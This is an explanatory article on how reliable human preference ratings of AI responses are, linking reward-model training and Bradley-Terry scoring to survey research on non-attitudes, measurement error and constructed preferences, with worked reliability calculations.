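# Reliability of human preference ratings of AI responses on value-laden and generic content

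## What a preference rating is and how its consistency is measured

A preference rating is a person's judgment of AI responses, given either as a score for one response or as a choice between two or more. AI developers collect these ratings to train and compare language models. Annotators, the people who give the ratings, include paid workers and ordinary users. A rating is reliable to the extent that the same person would give it again.

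Developers mostly treat a rating as a record of what the annotator prefers. Survey research gives some reason to doubt this, since people readily answer questions they have no opinion on and form some preferences only while answering. How far this applies to ratings of AI responses may depend on the content. Generic content consists of greetings, thanks and similar exchanges, which give an annotator little reason to prefer one response over another. Value-laden content is content whose evaluation depends on contested moral or political values.

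Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give one generic and one value-laden example from PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored AI responses on a scale up to 100. In the generic example, an annotator saw the greeting "Hello" with the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored the reply 10, 50 and 100. In the value-laden example, an AI agreed with the political statement "Anyone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person", and an annotator scored that agreement 63 on one occasion and 85 on another. The researchers had already selected both examples for differing by at least 15 points, so they don't show how often either kind of content produces unstable scores.

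### From a rating to a reward model

A rating begins with a prompt and one or more responses to it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a task in which participants saw a query with Response A and Response B side by side and indicated which they would rather receive, using five options: A much better, A slightly better, about the same, B slightly better, B much better. The instructions asked for an overall preference, and participants could add a note explaining their choice. Other tasks show one response and ask for a score from 1 to 5, or a thumbs up or down.

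According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers commonly train on comparisons and keep scores as supplementary data. They can also turn scores into comparisons by pairing the highest-scoring of several responses to a prompt with a lower-scoring one. Preparing ratings for training discards a good deal of information. Some early work on language models used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so an annotator who saw no difference between two responses still had to favor one. The developers then reduced the eight points to a binary label before training, which erased the difference between a slight preference and a strong one.

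A preference rating is recorded as a prompt and two responses, one marked as preferred and the other as dispreferred. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* specifies this format for its customers. The label records only that the annotator chose one response over the other, so both may be wrong.

Developers then fit a reward model to many such records. This is a model that predicts which response people prefer. In the usual construction, which Lambert sets out, the developer takes a language model and adds a small output layer, so that the model reads a prompt and a response and produces a single number, the reward. The link between rewards and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. If response A has reward a and response B has reward b, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

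P(A over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Only the gap between the rewards matters. Adding 5 to both leaves the probability as it was.

Suppose 100 annotators compare A and B, and 75 choose A. The formula gives 0.75 when the gap a − b equals the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. Any two rewards with this gap fit equally well, such as 1.10 and 0, or 6.10 and 5. Training finds the gap by minimizing the total penalty over all records, where the penalty for each record is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response the annotator chose. At a gap of 1.10, the penalty is 0.29 for each vote for A and 1.39 for each vote for B, and any other gap makes the total over the 100 votes larger. Real training uses many different pairs, often with few votes on each, and the network has to apply what it learns from one pair to others.

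In the last step, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

The 75 votes in this example could have come from 75 people who firmly prefer A, with the other 25 firmly preferring B. They could also have come from 50 people who firmly prefer A and 50 who have no preference and answer at random, which on average adds 25 votes to each side. The formula gives the same gap of 1.10 in both cases because it has no term for whether an annotator would make the same choice again.

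### Where developers use human ratings in 2026

Developers of leading models still use human ratings. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 1, 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says the company engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, lists human-preference data among the material for post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant.

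Ratings also determine models' public rankings. Arena, a company that shows users two anonymous responses and asks for a vote, says it had collected more than 82 million votes by June (Arena, 2026). It converts the votes into a leaderboard with the Bradley-Terry model, according to its *FAQ*.

Lambert notes that leading developers do not publish how much they rely on human ratings compared with ratings by other AI models, and that many smaller teams use no human data because of its cost. Ghafouri and colleagues say human feedback may matter less as developers turn to tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, but they expect it to stay central to safety training, personalization and evaluation. Those are also the areas where annotators are most likely to face questions of values.

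### What the procedure assumes

Ghafouri and colleagues identify three assumptions in the pipeline: that the annotator has a preference about the response, that the task captures that preference, and that pooling answers recovers the true signal when annotators disagree.

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable when annotators share an understanding of what they are judging, their views persist across time and context, and the interface adds no systematic distortion. Disagreement is then mostly random error, which pooling ratings reduces. The researchers think many ordinary comparisons plausibly meet these conditions, particularly when one response is clearly better. They have doubts about open-ended judgments, such as whether an answer is politically neutral or whether advice is appropriate.

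Most existing criticism concerns the pooling of different people's ratings. Researchers in pluralistic alignment argue that disagreement often reflects real differences in values, which an average would erase, and some propose a separate reward model for each person or group. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that these proposals still take the preferences themselves for granted. Fitting a model to one annotator's preferences requires that annotator to have preferences that last.

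In *Lecture 8*, a 2026 lecture on preference data, Lambert is more pessimistic. The justification for fitting a single number to people's choices is a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1947. It shows that a single utility scale can represent a person's preferences if they meet a few conditions, one of which is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Lambert argues that essentially none of these conditions hold in RLHF, since preferences drift during and after labeling, depend on framing and can be circular. But Lambert also describes the formula in the textbook as an approximation that often works well in practice. How good the approximation is for a given kind of content has to be tested, and it depends partly on whether people give the same ratings when asked again.

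### Reliability, agreement and validity

Test-retest reliability is how closely one person's ratings of the same item agree on separate occasions. Inter-rater agreement is how closely different people's ratings of the same item agree. Researchers can also compare one person's ratings of related items. They may use a framing pair (two items that ask the same thing in different words), show the same two responses with their positions swapped, or check whether the person takes a similar stance on several items that involve the same value.

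A rating is valid if it measures what its users want it to measure. Reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI, illustrates the difference with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Its readings are consistent but wrong, so it is reliable but not valid. A thermometer whose readings vary at random is neither reliable nor valid.

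An annotator who always picks the response on the left will earn a perfect test-retest score if a researcher shows the same pairs again in the same positions. If the researcher swaps the positions, the annotator will pick the other response in every pair, which exposes a bias that didn't show in the first retest.

Retests cannot detect some faults in preference ratings, such as annotators interpreting the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can apply that reading consistently for months. Their ratings are stable and probably reflect real preferences, but at least one of them is rating a different quality from the one the developer intended. To detect this, a researcher has to interview annotators about how they read the question or test statistically whether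 an item works differently for different groups.

Agreement between raters also does not establish validity. In a sample of 300 prompts, *TaP* (2025) found that language models acting as annotators agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, well above the rate among humans. The models may judge better, or they may share a habit, such as favoring longer answers. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that reliability statistics cannot detect a bias that every rater has. In the same sample, models agreed with humans close to 80% of the time, and about 90% in some cases. This is better evidence of validity, but it would not reveal a bias that models and humans share.

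### The measures

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two sets of labels match, whether the labels come from two people or from one person on two occasions. In the TaP sample, human annotators chose between "Response A Win", "Response B Win" and "Tie", and their agreement was nearly 80%.

Some of that agreement would occur by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

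Chance agreement is the rate at which the two sets of labels would match if each set kept its own proportions but the labels were assigned at random. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. In a hypothetical example, one annotator labels 100 responses as acceptable or harmful, then labels the same responses again a week later.

| | Second session: acceptable | Second session: harmful | Total |
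|---|---|---|---|
| First session: acceptable | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| First session: harmful | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The labels match on 90 of the 100 responses. But the annotator called 90% of the responses acceptable each time, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. This modest figure reflects a real inconsistency, since only half of the responses that the annotator first called harmful got the same label again.

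Kappa can also mislead, because it depends on how common each label is. If the annotator had called half of the responses harmful in each session and still changed ten labels, five in each direction, raw agreement would again be 90%, but kappa would be 0.80. For the same reason, the 80% agreement in TaP could correspond to a kappa of about 0.7 if the annotators used all three options equally, or about 0.6 if they split their choices evenly between A and B and almost never declared a tie.

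Ordinary kappa also treats ratings of 4 and 5 on a five-point scale as disagreeing just as much as ratings of 1 and 5. Weighted kappa counts close ratings as partial agreement. Krippendorff's alpha can do this too, and it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance.

For scores on a long scale, researchers often report the retest correlation, which is the Pearson correlation between first and second scores. In classical test theory, each score is a true value plus random error, and the retest correlation estimates the share of the variation in scores that comes from true values. The typical error for a single score is the standard deviation of the scores multiplied by the square root of one minus the correlation. If an annotator's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and a retest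 correlation of 0.75, the typical error is 10 points.

A retest correlation can miss a change that matters. If an annotator scores four responses 30, 50, 70 and 90, and a month later scores them 10, 30, 50 and 70, the correlation is exactly 1 even though every score fell by 20 points. The correlation can also be low when scores barely change. If scores of 80, 82 and 84 become 82, 84 and 80, the correlation is −0.5, although no score moved by more than 4 points. The correlation also doesn't distinguish between reasons for a change, such as a careless click or a change of mind.

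When people answer the same question many times, a convenient measure is response stability, the share of times a person gives their own most frequent answer. Even someone who answered a two-way question ten times by tossing a coin would average about 62%.

### Why disagreement between people is a different matter

Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, each judge the same ten pairs of responses and judge them again a week later. Ana always chooses the more informative response and Ben the more comforting one. In five of the pairs, the same response is both, so they agree on those five and disagree on the rest. Each makes the same ten choices the second time. If both tossed coins instead, they would still agree on about half of the pairs, but each would repeat only about half of their own choices. A researcher with only the first week's ratings would see about 50% agreement in either case and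 could not tell whether the annotators had stable preferences or chose at random.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale. Agreement between annotators was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 for similarity of meaning, 0.37 for overall similarity and 0.61 for similarity of form. The annotators also rated some pairs a second time, after a substantial delay and with the responses in reverse order, and every repeat rating fell within one point of the original. This is a lenient standard, since an annotator who chose randomly between 3 and 4 would also meet it, and judging similarity is a different task from stating a preference. Still, the low agreement between annotators does not show that each of them rated inconsistently.

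Most preference datasets can be used only to measure agreement between different annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that the same annotator seldom rates the same response twice in widely used datasets, so researchers who want to know whether annotators would give the same rating again usually have to collect new data.

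## Answers from people who hold no opinion

When political scientists asked the same people the same questions twice, many gave a different answer the second time. Researchers have argued since the 1960s about why. Some think many respondents had no opinion and answered anyway. Others think most people have stable opinions that survey questions measure badly. AI developers face the same uncertainty when an annotator reverses a rating.

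### Converse's panel study

The American political scientist Philip Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), used interviews conducted with the same voters in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Each time, interviewers read out statements about policies such as school desegregation and foreign aid. One was that Washington should leave electric power, housing and similar matters "for private businessmen to handle". According to *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of this research, interviewers first told people that nobody expected them to have an opinion on everything. Those with an opinion then chose from five options ranging from strong agreement to strong disagreement.

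On a typical issue, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected from random answers. Smith puts the correlations between answers two years apart at roughly 0.3 to 0.5. The correlation for the power and housing statement was lower, at 0.24 between 1956 and 1958. Party loyalty, measured in the same interviews, was far more stable.

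Real changes of mind are an unlikely explanation for the switched answers. The overall split of opinion hardly moved, so switches in one direction would have had to nearly cancel out switches in the other. Converse also found that the 1956 answers predicted the 1960 answers about as well as the 1958 answers did. If people's views had drifted gradually, answers four years apart should have resembled each other less than answers two years apart.

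Converse proposed that the public consists of two groups: people who hold a fixed opinion on the issue and give it every time, and people who have no opinion and answer at random. In a 1970 essay, Converse called the second group's answers non-attitudes.

Researchers can test this "black and white" model by interviewing the same people three times. Suppose that 40 out of 100 people have fixed opinions, split evenly between the two sides, and the other 60 toss a coin each time. Between the first and second interviews, about 30 people change sides, all of them coin-tossers. The 70 whose answers stay the same are the 40 with fixed opinions and 30 coin-tossers who happened to repeat themselves. The model predicts no correlation between second and third answers among the 30 who changed, and a correlation of 40/70, or about 0.57, among the other 70.

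For the power and housing statement, Converse predicted correlations of 0 and 0.47 for the two groups, and the observed correlations were 0.004 and 0.49. The fit was worse for the other issues. People who had changed sides tended slightly to keep their new position, which Converse attributed to a small number of genuine converts. Converse estimated that less than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on power and housing, the lowest figure for any of the eight issues.

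Some of the people that estimate counts as having no opinion may have been torn. Smith notes that Converse recognized the difference but grouped the undecided with those who had no opinion when applying the model. But in 1958, 23% of the people who were undecided about power and housing had been to college, compared with 4.3% of those who said they had no opinion. The undecided were also more interested in politics. Similarly, an annotator who calls two AI responses "about the same" may find the choice difficult or may be indifferent.

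Ghafouri and colleagues apply Converse's argument to AI feedback, although they say his interviews were months apart when the gap was about two years. They don't claim that all annotation resembles these surveys, since choosing between two concrete responses is sometimes more direct than taking a position on an abstract policy.

### Opinions about laws that do not exist

Researchers can also ask about something nobody could have an opinion on. Smith reports that in a 1980 study by George Bishop and colleagues, 33% of a sample from the Cincinnati area took a side on legislation the researchers had made up. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a national sample about two real but very obscure bills, and 26% to 31% of people offered opinions.

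Many of these answers were not random. One of the bills was the Monetary Control Act, which dealt with bank regulation. Some respondents guessed from the name that it was meant to curb inflation and supported it because they wanted that. Their answers reflected a real opinion about inflation, though they had none about the bill. If asked again, they might well make the same guess and give the same answer.

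People with no opinion may still answer consistently, which Converse's model doesn't allow for because it treats their answers as coin tosses. Smith describes several other habits that can produce an answer without an opinion, including agreeing with whatever the interviewer reads out and choosing a safe middle option. Someone who follows such a habit every time looks perfectly reliable, so a retest can't show whether they hold an opinion. An annotator who knows nothing about a tax proposal could likewise prefer the more confident-sounding explanation of it in every session.

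### Why people answer anyway

Smith reports that some of Converse's interviewees indicated they were answering mainly out of courtesy or to avoid looking ignorant. In 1991, the psychologist Jon Krosnick offered a more general explanation using the term satisficing, coined by Herbert Simon for settling on a good enough option.

In Krosnick's account, answering a question carefully takes four steps: working out what it means, searching memory for relevant information, combining that information into a judgment, and translating it into one of the available options. Someone who does all four halfheartedly is satisficing weakly, and may take the first option that seems acceptable. Someone who skips the middle two steps is satisficing strongly, and may agree with any statement, give every item the same score or choose at random. Krosnick expected more satisficing when a question is difficult, the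 respondent finds this kind of thinking hard, or motivation is low.

A satisficer may still have an opinion. A tired annotator who clicks through the last fifty comparisons might have had clear preferences on many of them if they had read them properly, but their ratings would look like those of someone with no preferences.

Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, tested how respondents' effort affects the consistency of their answers. Respondents typically chose between two hypothetical political candidates, each described by a list of attributes, and saw the same choice again a few questions later. In one experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people a time limit. With two seconds per choice, about 50% gave a different answer the second time, the rate expected from tossing a coin. With six seconds, 26% did. In separate surveys without these limits, reversals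 fell as people spent longer on the question, up to about ten seconds, and then leveled off at around 22%. Haste therefore explains only some of the inconsistency.

### The reply that the questions were at fault

In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) reanalyzed Converse's data and reached the opposite conclusion, attributing nearly all the inconsistency in answers to vague questions and response options, and almost none to the respondents.

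The power and housing statement shows how this could happen. Smith points out that it covers two subjects and that "handle" could mean almost anything. A person might favor private power companies under strict public regulation, and private housing with some public housing for the poor. This person could strongly agree because both industries would be mostly private, or strongly disagree because the statement leaves out the safeguards. Either answer is reasonable, and the person could switch between them from one day to the next without changing their opinion.

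Achen's statistical argument depends on having three interviews. With two, a low correlation could mean that opinions changed or that the questions measured them poorly. A third interview helps because error and change leave different patterns. Error weakens every correlation by the same amount, however long the gap, while change accumulates. A simple version of the correction, from the sociologist David Heise, writes each observed correlation as a product:

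r₁₂ = ρ × s₁₂

r₂₃ = ρ × s₂₃

r₁₃ = ρ × s₁₂ × s₂₃

Here r₁₂ is the observed correlation between the first and second interviews, ρ is the reliability of a single answer, and s₁₂ is the correlation between the underlying attitudes at those two times. Solving for the unknowns gives

ρ = (r₁₂ × r₂₃) / r₁₃

s₁₂ = r₁₃ / r₂₃

s₂₃ = r₁₃ / r₁₂

If all three observed correlations are 0.4, reliability is 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.4, or 0.4, and both stabilities are 0.4 / 0.4, or 1. The answers are very noisy, but the underlying attitude does not change. If the correlation between the first and third interviews were 0.2, reliability would be 0.8 and each stability 0.5, which would mean that the answers measured opinions fairly accurately and that the opinions were changing. Converse's data resembled the first case, so Achen could conclude that attitudes were stable.

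The correction assumes that reliability is the same in all three interviews, that errors in one are unrelated to errors in another, and that change in the second interval does not depend on what came before the first. Real data often violate these assumptions. Smith reports that 6 of 36 stability estimates in one reanalysis of Converse's panel, and 16 of 32 from other data, were above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. The correction also counts some real changes as error, such as when a person's view swings back and forth with mood, because these swings do not accumulate over time.

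A more basic difficulty is that Converse's model fits the same numbers. In the earlier example of 40 people with fixed opinions and 60 coin-tossers, all three correlations are 0.4, so the correction gives a reliability of 0.4 and a perfectly stable attitude, even though most of the group has no attitude. This happens because the "underlying attitude" in the formula is a person's average answer over many hypothetical repetitions. For a coin-tosser, that average is always halfway between the two sides, so it is perfectly stable. The correction can show that the inconsistency is random, but not whether the randomness comes from the question or from the person.

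### Evidence that might separate the two accounts

If the instability comes from missing opinions, people who know and care little about politics should be the least consistent, whereas vague questions should affect everyone to some degree. Achen and Robert Erikson, another political scientist, found no such difference between people in Converse's panel, and Smith repeated the analysis with essentially the same result. Other surveys gave mixed results. But general interest in politics is a crude guide to whether someone has thought about a particular issue. When Schuman and Presser asked people how important the specific issue was to them, those who considered it more important answered more consistently. Converse had seen something similar among people who raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview.

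In a later panel, interviewers asked people to rate politicians on a "feeling thermometer", a numerical scale from cold to warm. Smith reports that the correlation between people's ratings over two years was 0.72 for Senator Edward Kennedy and 0.45 for Senator Henry Jackson, who was less well known. The questions differed only in the name, so the scale itself is unlikely to explain the difference. Views of Jackson may have changed more, but Smith finds it more plausible that many people had little opinion of him.

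Researchers can also check whether people who change sides show any pattern in their other answers. People who answer at random should show none. Smith measured how well answers on power and housing matched answers on four related domestic issues, using a coefficient where 0 means no association. It averaged 0.45 in 1956 and 0.41 in 1958 among people who answered consistently, compared with 0.09 and 0.13 among those who had changed sides, whose answers were much closer to random, though not fully random. Smith concluded that answers lie on a continuum from empty guesses to settled opinions, with many people holding loose leanings in between.

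### Averaging several questions

Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder revived the measurement-error argument in 2008 with a simpler method. They averaged each person's answers to many questions in one broad area, such as economic policy, so that errors on individual questions would tend to cancel out. The averages were much more stable over time than single answers. The researchers took this as evidence that most people have stable opinions, at least about broad areas of policy.

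The expected gain is easy to calculate. If a single question has a reliability of ρ, the average of k equally good questions about the same attitude has a reliability of

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If each question has a reliability of 0.4, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.73 for an average of four questions and 0.94 for an average of 25. Real gains are smaller because survey questions on related policies don't all measure the same thing. *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* (Freeder, Lenz and Turney, 2019) found that the correlation between a panel's answers in 1972 and 1976 rose from 0.43 for single economic questions to 0.61 for an average of four.

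Freeder and colleagues object that averaging removes randomness from any source, including randomness in the opinions themselves. Suppose that, in the group of 100, the 40 people with fixed opinions each take the same side on every question, and the other 60 toss a coin for each one. As the number of questions grows, every coin-tosser's average settles near the midpoint in both interviews, while the others stay at the two ends. With k questions, the correlation between interviews for the whole group is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6/k), or 0.73 for four questions and 0.94 for 25. The measurement-error account predicts the same figures. A nearly perfect correlation is therefore possible even when 60% of the group have no opinion on any of the questions.

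The term "measurement error" also covers several problems, including inattention, which better wording would not fix. *Using Multiple Measures to Gauge and Reduce Survey Error*, a set of slides by Ansolabehere, lists inattentive respondents as a source of it alongside vague concepts and confusing wording.

### What later work found

Freeder and colleagues grouped survey respondents by whether, in both interviews, they placed the candidates or parties on the correct sides of each other on each issue. They then compared how stable each group's multi-question averages were between interviews. In the 1972–76 panel, the correlation was 0.88 among people who placed the candidates correctly on all four issues and 0.36 among those who placed them correctly on none. Averaged over six panels from the United States and Britain, the figures were 0.82 and 0.34. Adding more questions increased stability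 in the knowledgeable group but did little for the others.

If poor questions were the main cause, averaging should have helped both groups. The researchers concluded that much of the instability is in the opinions themselves and that only about 20% to 40% of Americans have stable views on many policy issues. The result is persuasive, but the figure of 0.88 rests on few people, because only 8% of respondents in the 1972–76 panel placed the candidates correctly on all four issues. Most of the averages covered economic policy. A correlation of 0.34 is also well above zero, so the people with the least knowledge were not all answering at random. The researchers take no position on whether knowledge makes opinions more stable or whether people with firm opinions learn where the parties stand.

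Jenke and King reject both traditional explanations. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people changed their answer when asked the same two-option question again within minutes, which left little time for a change of mind. They also rewrote four questions from a major election survey to follow current best practice, and none of the changes had a statistically significant effect on how often people switched answers. They argue that human decisions are inherently variable, so even a person who knows which option is better will sometimes choose the other.

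In one experiment, researchers told people that one candidate had, for example, a three in four chance of being the better choice, and asked them to vote in several contests. Always voting for that candidate gives the best odds, but across eight versions of the experiment, about half of the respondents spread their votes between the candidates. This shows that people's choices can vary even when they have been told the relevant odds, but a stated probability about an otherwise unknown candidate is a poor substitute for a political opinion.

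Jenke and King may also be too quick to dismiss the questions as a cause of inconsistent answers. They found that people reversed themselves more often on questions that took longer to answer. Almost nobody changed their answer about gender, while 53% changed their position on a long question about environmental regulation. That question offered seven positions, which gives more room for small shifts, but they themselves advise writing simpler questions. Their case against missing opinions as an explanation relies mainly on earlier research into political issues. Nobody has a prior opinion of a hypothetical candidate, so the respondents in most of these surveys were forming a preference as they read, much as annotators do when they compare two AI responses.

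Zaller and Feldman (1992) proposed that people answer survey questions based on whichever considerations come to mind at the time. If so, people may answer inconsistently even on issues they care about.

### What 68% agreement can mean

Suppose annotators choose one AI response from each pair in a set, and make the same choice 68% of the time when they judge the pairs again later. At least two very different groups of annotators would produce this figure.

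In the first group, everyone has a favorite in every pair and picks it 80% of the time. Two choices match if the annotator picks the favorite twice or the other response twice, so agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Jenke and King use the same reasoning to express the expected rate of reversals as 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing a given option. This is 0.32 when p is 0.8.

In the second group, 36% of judgments are fixed and 64% are random. The fixed judgments always match and the random ones match half the time, so the overall match rate is 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. The random judgments might all come from the same annotators, or each annotator might have firm preferences about some pairs and none about others.

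A third reading of each pair does not help distinguish the two groups. All three choices agree in 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 52% of cases in the first group and in 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 52% in the second. The rates match because three two-way choices are either unanimous or split two to one, and in a split, two of the three possible pairings disagree. Since the rate of pairwise disagreement is 0.32 in both groups, the rate of unanimity must be 1 − 1.5 × 0.32 = 0.52, however the annotators make their choices.

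Converse's test has the same limit when equal numbers favor each side. If an annotator who picks their favorite 80% of the time chooses A and then B, either choice is equally likely to be the exception, so the third choice is as likely to be A as B. Annotators who change sides therefore look like coin-tossers even though all of them have a favorite. Among annotators who choose the same response twice, the correlation between second and third choices is 0.53 in both groups. Converse conceded in a note that response probabilities spread across the whole range could fit the issues that departed from the model. For power and housing, he thought he could explain the data without people whose probabilities were between 0.6 and 0.9, but he did not show that there were none.

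With four readings the groups begin to differ:

| Four choices by one annotator on one pair | Everyone picks a favorite 80% of the time | 36% fixed, 64% coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 41% | 44% |
| Three to one | 44% | 32% |
| Two to two | 15% | 24% |

The gap of 3 percentage points in unanimous choices could easily be chance, because with 500 sets of four choices the typical sampling error on that figure is about 2 points. Two-two splits are more informative because the gap is about 9 points.

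These calculations assume only two options, equal numbers of people favoring each, and fair coins. They also assume that no one's preference changes between readings and that each choice is independent of earlier ones. An annotator who remembers a previous choice and repeats it will look more settled than they are, and four readings of the same pair give more chances for this to happen. If the assumptions hold, 41% and 44% are the lowest and highest rates of unanimity that any mixture of strong, weak and absent preferences can produce alongside 68% agreement. Most real groups would fall between them, and many different mixtures would give the same rate.

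According to Freeder and colleagues, Jennifer Hill and Hanspeter Kriesi in 2001 fitted models that allowed for several types of respondent to data from panels interviewed four times. Their results favored Converse's and Zaller's accounts over an explanation based on measurement error.

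## Preferences formed while the question is being answered

People can have real reasons for a preference that they work out only when someone asks. Their answer then depends partly on how the question directs their attention. Psychologists call preferences formed this way constructed preferences. They are a third explanation for unstable answers, alongside Converse's view that many people have no opinion and Achen's view that vague questions measure stable opinions badly.

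### Choosing a bet and putting a price on it

The best-known evidence comes from gambling. The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 male undergraduates to imagine playing bets like these:

- Safer bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- Long shot: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

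Both bets are worth about $3.95 on average. The students saw the bets in pairs and chose the one in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the same bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each.

Anyone with a single ranking of the two bets should ask more for the one they chose, but the students often asked more for the other. Across six pairs, they chose the safer bet about half the time but put the higher price on it only 12% of the time.

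| | Higher price for safer bet | Higher price for long shot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose safer bet | 8.5% | 42.5% | 51.0% |
| Chose long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% | 49.0% |
| Total | 11.6% | 88.4% | 100% |

Of the 173 students, 127 reversed themselves in every pair where they chose the safer bet, later asking a higher price for the long shot. The students had also rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, and those ratings were as high when they reversed themselves as when they were consistent, so indifference doesn't explain the reversals.

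Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested whether random error could be responsible. Suppose each student has one true ranking and sometimes misreports it, at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. Let p be the share of cases in which the student truly prefers the safer bet, and let a, b, c and d be the four shares in the body of the table, read from left to right and top to bottom. The two error rates then cancel out, leaving

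p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

The right-hand side is about 0.29. But p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, when p is one half, so no true ranking fits the data. If p were one half, the two kinds of reversal would also have to be equally common, but one was almost 14 times as common as the other.

Lichtenstein and Slovic propose that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward, usually by too little, whereas people choosing between two bets have no such starting point and give more weight to the odds. A second experiment supported this explanation. The larger the long shot's prize was relative to the other bet's, the more people priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but relative prize size had almost no relation to which bet they chose (−0.03).

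In a third experiment, 14 students played the bets for real money. They made each choice and set each price three times, and before the last round the researcher reminded them of their earlier answers and urged them to reconsider. In their final answers, they still asked more for the long shot in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the safer bet. The researchers then interviewed 11 of them about the inconsistency. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three gave in only when the researcher showed how a trader could exploit their answers to take money from them indefinitely. Two refused to change anything and insisted that both answers reflected how they felt.

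In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among patrons of a Las Vegas casino. Economists then spent years trying to eliminate it. Some succeeded by having people trade repeatedly in markets where they received feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

A retest might not reveal these reversals. A person who always looks first at the prize when pricing and at the odds when choosing could give the same prices and the same choices every time. Both sets of answers would be reliable, but the prices would rank the bets differently from the choices.

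### What the reversals say about preferences

Economic theory usually assumes that people's rankings do not depend on how someone asks for them. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic reviewed two decades of experiments that contradict this assumption. He thinks the evidence best fits the view that people form their preferences while answering the question.

In a 1990 study of why reversals happen, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman added a third option, a fixed sum of money, to check whether people's choices were circular. Only 10% of the reversals involved circular choices, and the rest arose because pricing and choosing gave different results, with overpricing of the long shot as the main cause. In another study, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were nonmonetary, such as movie passes and restaurant dinners. This makes sense if asking for a dollar amount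 draws attention to dollar prizes.

The effect also occurs outside gambling. In one experiment, 67% of people chose a road safety program that saved more lives over one that saved fewer at a lower cost per life. Other participants saw the same programs with one figure missing and filled in a number that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the program that saved more lives.

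Researchers disagree about why people's rankings depend on the task. Slovic and colleagues think that the task changes how much weight people give each feature. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) argue that it changes how people combine the features. In some conditions, people seemed to add the odds and the prize when rating a bet's attractiveness but to multiply them when pricing it.

Slovic applies the idea to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs and surgical treatments. Raters probably construct little of their preference on the spot when comparing a correct AI answer with an obviously wrong one, but they might construct much of it when comparing two careful answers about euthanasia.

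### Scores and choices in AI feedback

The gambling experiments compared choices with prices, so they don't settle whether AI developers can safely convert scores into choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic had found earlier that ratings of a bet's attractiveness, like choices, depended mainly on the odds.

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) directly compared two ways of rating AI responses. They recruited 33 people from a graduate computer science course and used 720 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset. In one task, the annotators scored single responses from 1 to 5 for quality. In the other, they saw both responses in a pair together and chose the better one or said they had no preference. The same people did both tasks at different times, with the items reshuffled.

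The researchers then worked out which response each annotator's scores favored, treating equal scores as no preference, and compared the result with that annotator's direct choice.

| Comparison | Same preference | Same preference, or no preference in at least one |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator's scores and own choices | 60% | 88% |
| Two annotators' choices | 59% | 81% |
| Two annotators' scores | 54% | 86% |

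In 12% of cases, an annotator's scores favored one response and their direct choice favored the other. In another 28%, the annotator expressed a preference in one task but not the other. Annotators' scores matched their own choices about as often as one person's choices matched another's. The gap is somewhat larger in weighted kappa, which was 0.50 between a person's scores and their own choices and 0.40 between two people's choices.

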